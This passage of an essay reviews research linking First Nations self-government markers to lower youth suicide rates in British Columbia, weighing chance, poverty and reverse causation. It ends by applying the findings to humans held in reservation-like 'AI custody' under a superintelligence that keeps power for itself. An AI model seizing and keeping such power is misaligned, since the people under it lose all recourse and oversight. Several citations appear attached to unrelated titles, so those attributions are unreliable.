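The closest real parallel to a self-running reservation is a people that governs some of its own affairs under a stronger state. First Nations are Indigenous peoples in Canada other than the Inuit and Métis, and many live on reserves. According to *Evaluation of a longitudinal digital citizen science initiative*, First Nations do not hold title to this land, and the Crown holds it in trust for each band, or local community.

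Chandler and Lalonde's *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations* describes two studies of suicide in nearly 200 bands in British Columbia. They theorise that people are at greater risk of suicide when they lose a sense of connection to their own past and future. They had asked adolescents in a psychiatric hospital why they were still the same person despite the changes in their lives. About 85 per cent of the actively suicidal patients could not give a workable answer, while the other patients could. Chandler and Lalonde thought whole communities might need a similar connection, which they called cultural continuity.

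The first study covered 1987 to 1992 and compared bands on six markers: self-government, an early start on claiming traditional land, buildings for cultural activities, and control over schooling, health services, and police and fire services. Bands with any given marker had a lower youth suicide rate than bands without it. The rate was 137.5 per 100,000 young people a year in bands with none of the six markers and zero in bands with all six.

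The largest difference was between bands with self-government, at 18.2 deaths per 100,000 a year, and bands without it, at 121.0. But only about 2,200 young people lived in self-governing bands, so the lower rate represents about two deaths in five years. At the higher rate, there would have been about 13. The difference is unlikely to be pure chance, but a few more deaths would have changed the lower rate a great deal.

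The second study covered 1993 to 2000, included adults and added two markers: a majority of women on the band council and local control of child and family services. The pattern was the same, and bands with all eight markers had no suicides. The pattern therefore lasted, but the researchers and most of the communities were the same as in the first study. In *Suicide among First Nations people, Métis and Inuit (2011-2016)*, a report for Canada's national statistics office, Kumar and Tjepkema note that nobody had yet published a similar replication from outside the province.

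#### How much chance could explain

Chandler and Lalonde emphasize that over half the bands had no youth suicides, and suggest that these communities may know something about prevention that others could learn. But with so few deaths, chance could produce the same result. In the first study, 97 young people died across 196 bands. If every band had been the same size and faced the same risk, chance alone would have left about 61 per cent of them without a death, compared with the actual 57 per cent.

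Chandler and Lalonde also state that over 90 per cent of the suicides in the first period occurred in under 10 per cent of the bands. That cannot be right for young people, because their deaths were spread over 85 bands. The association with the markers is better evidence than the uneven spread, because chance would not be expected to produce lower suicide rates in bands with more markers.

#### What else could explain it

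Poverty is an obvious alternative explanation. Chandler and Lalonde combined six measures of poverty, including crowding and unemployment, and found a weak and statistically non-significant correlation with suicide across the bands (*r* = 0.11). Kumar and Tjepkema found a much larger role for poverty. First Nations adults aged 25 or over were twice as likely to die by suicide as non-Indigenous adults, and income, employment, education, marital status and living on a reserve together accounted for 78 per cent of the excess risk.

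Both results can be right. Almost all the bands were poor, so poverty could explain much of the gap between First Nations and other Canadians without explaining why one band did better than another. In addition, the second study dealt with adults, while most of Chandler and Lalonde's evidence concerns young people.

Cause and effect might also run the other way, since a community with fewer deaths, less addiction and more experienced leaders would probably find it easier to win control of its schools. Self-government never appeared without other markers, and all but two of the self-governing bands had at least five, so the data cannot isolate its effect.

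It is also unclear what the markers measure. Penney (2008), in *Suicide in Inuit Nunaat*, observes that they could just as easily indicate how far a community controls its own affairs as how well it has preserved its culture. *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations* makes the same criticism. Five of the six original markers concern political or practical control, and only the marker for cultural buildings is plainly about culture.

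The Australian study offers some support for the cultural explanation. Youth suicide was 1.8 times as high in areas where Indigenous people took less part in cultural and community life, though it was unrelated to how many people spoke an Indigenous language at home. Gibson and colleagues could not test self-government, because Indigenous communities in Australia have so little of it.

The Inuit case shows that land rights do not prevent suicide by themselves. Penney notes that all the Inuit regions had settled their land claims, some as early as 1976. Yet Kumar and Tjepkema found that the Inuit suicide rate between 2011 and 2016 was about nine times the non-Indigenous rate. The rate might have been even higher without the settlements.

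The comparisons between bands all show that suicide was rarer in certain communities, but they don't show whether the people protected were the ones who took part in governing. A low suicide rate is also weak evidence that the other residents were happy.

#### Self-government that cannot grow

The British Columbia studies modestly support the idea that a dependent people fares better when it runs its own schools, clinics and police. A superintelligence could let people on a reservation run all of these, though the weak councils in the Japanese American camps suggest that their control should not be token.

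But the bands were also winning power back. *Trends in Adolescent Suicide by Method in the US, 1999-2020* treats five of the markers as signs of advocacy, protest and empowerment, including challenges to the federal government over land. A band that sues for its land can win, because Canadian courts can rule against the government. People in AI custody would have no court that could rule against the AI. They might run every school on Earth and still have no way to gain any power the AI had decided to keep, and no First Nations community in these studies was in that position.
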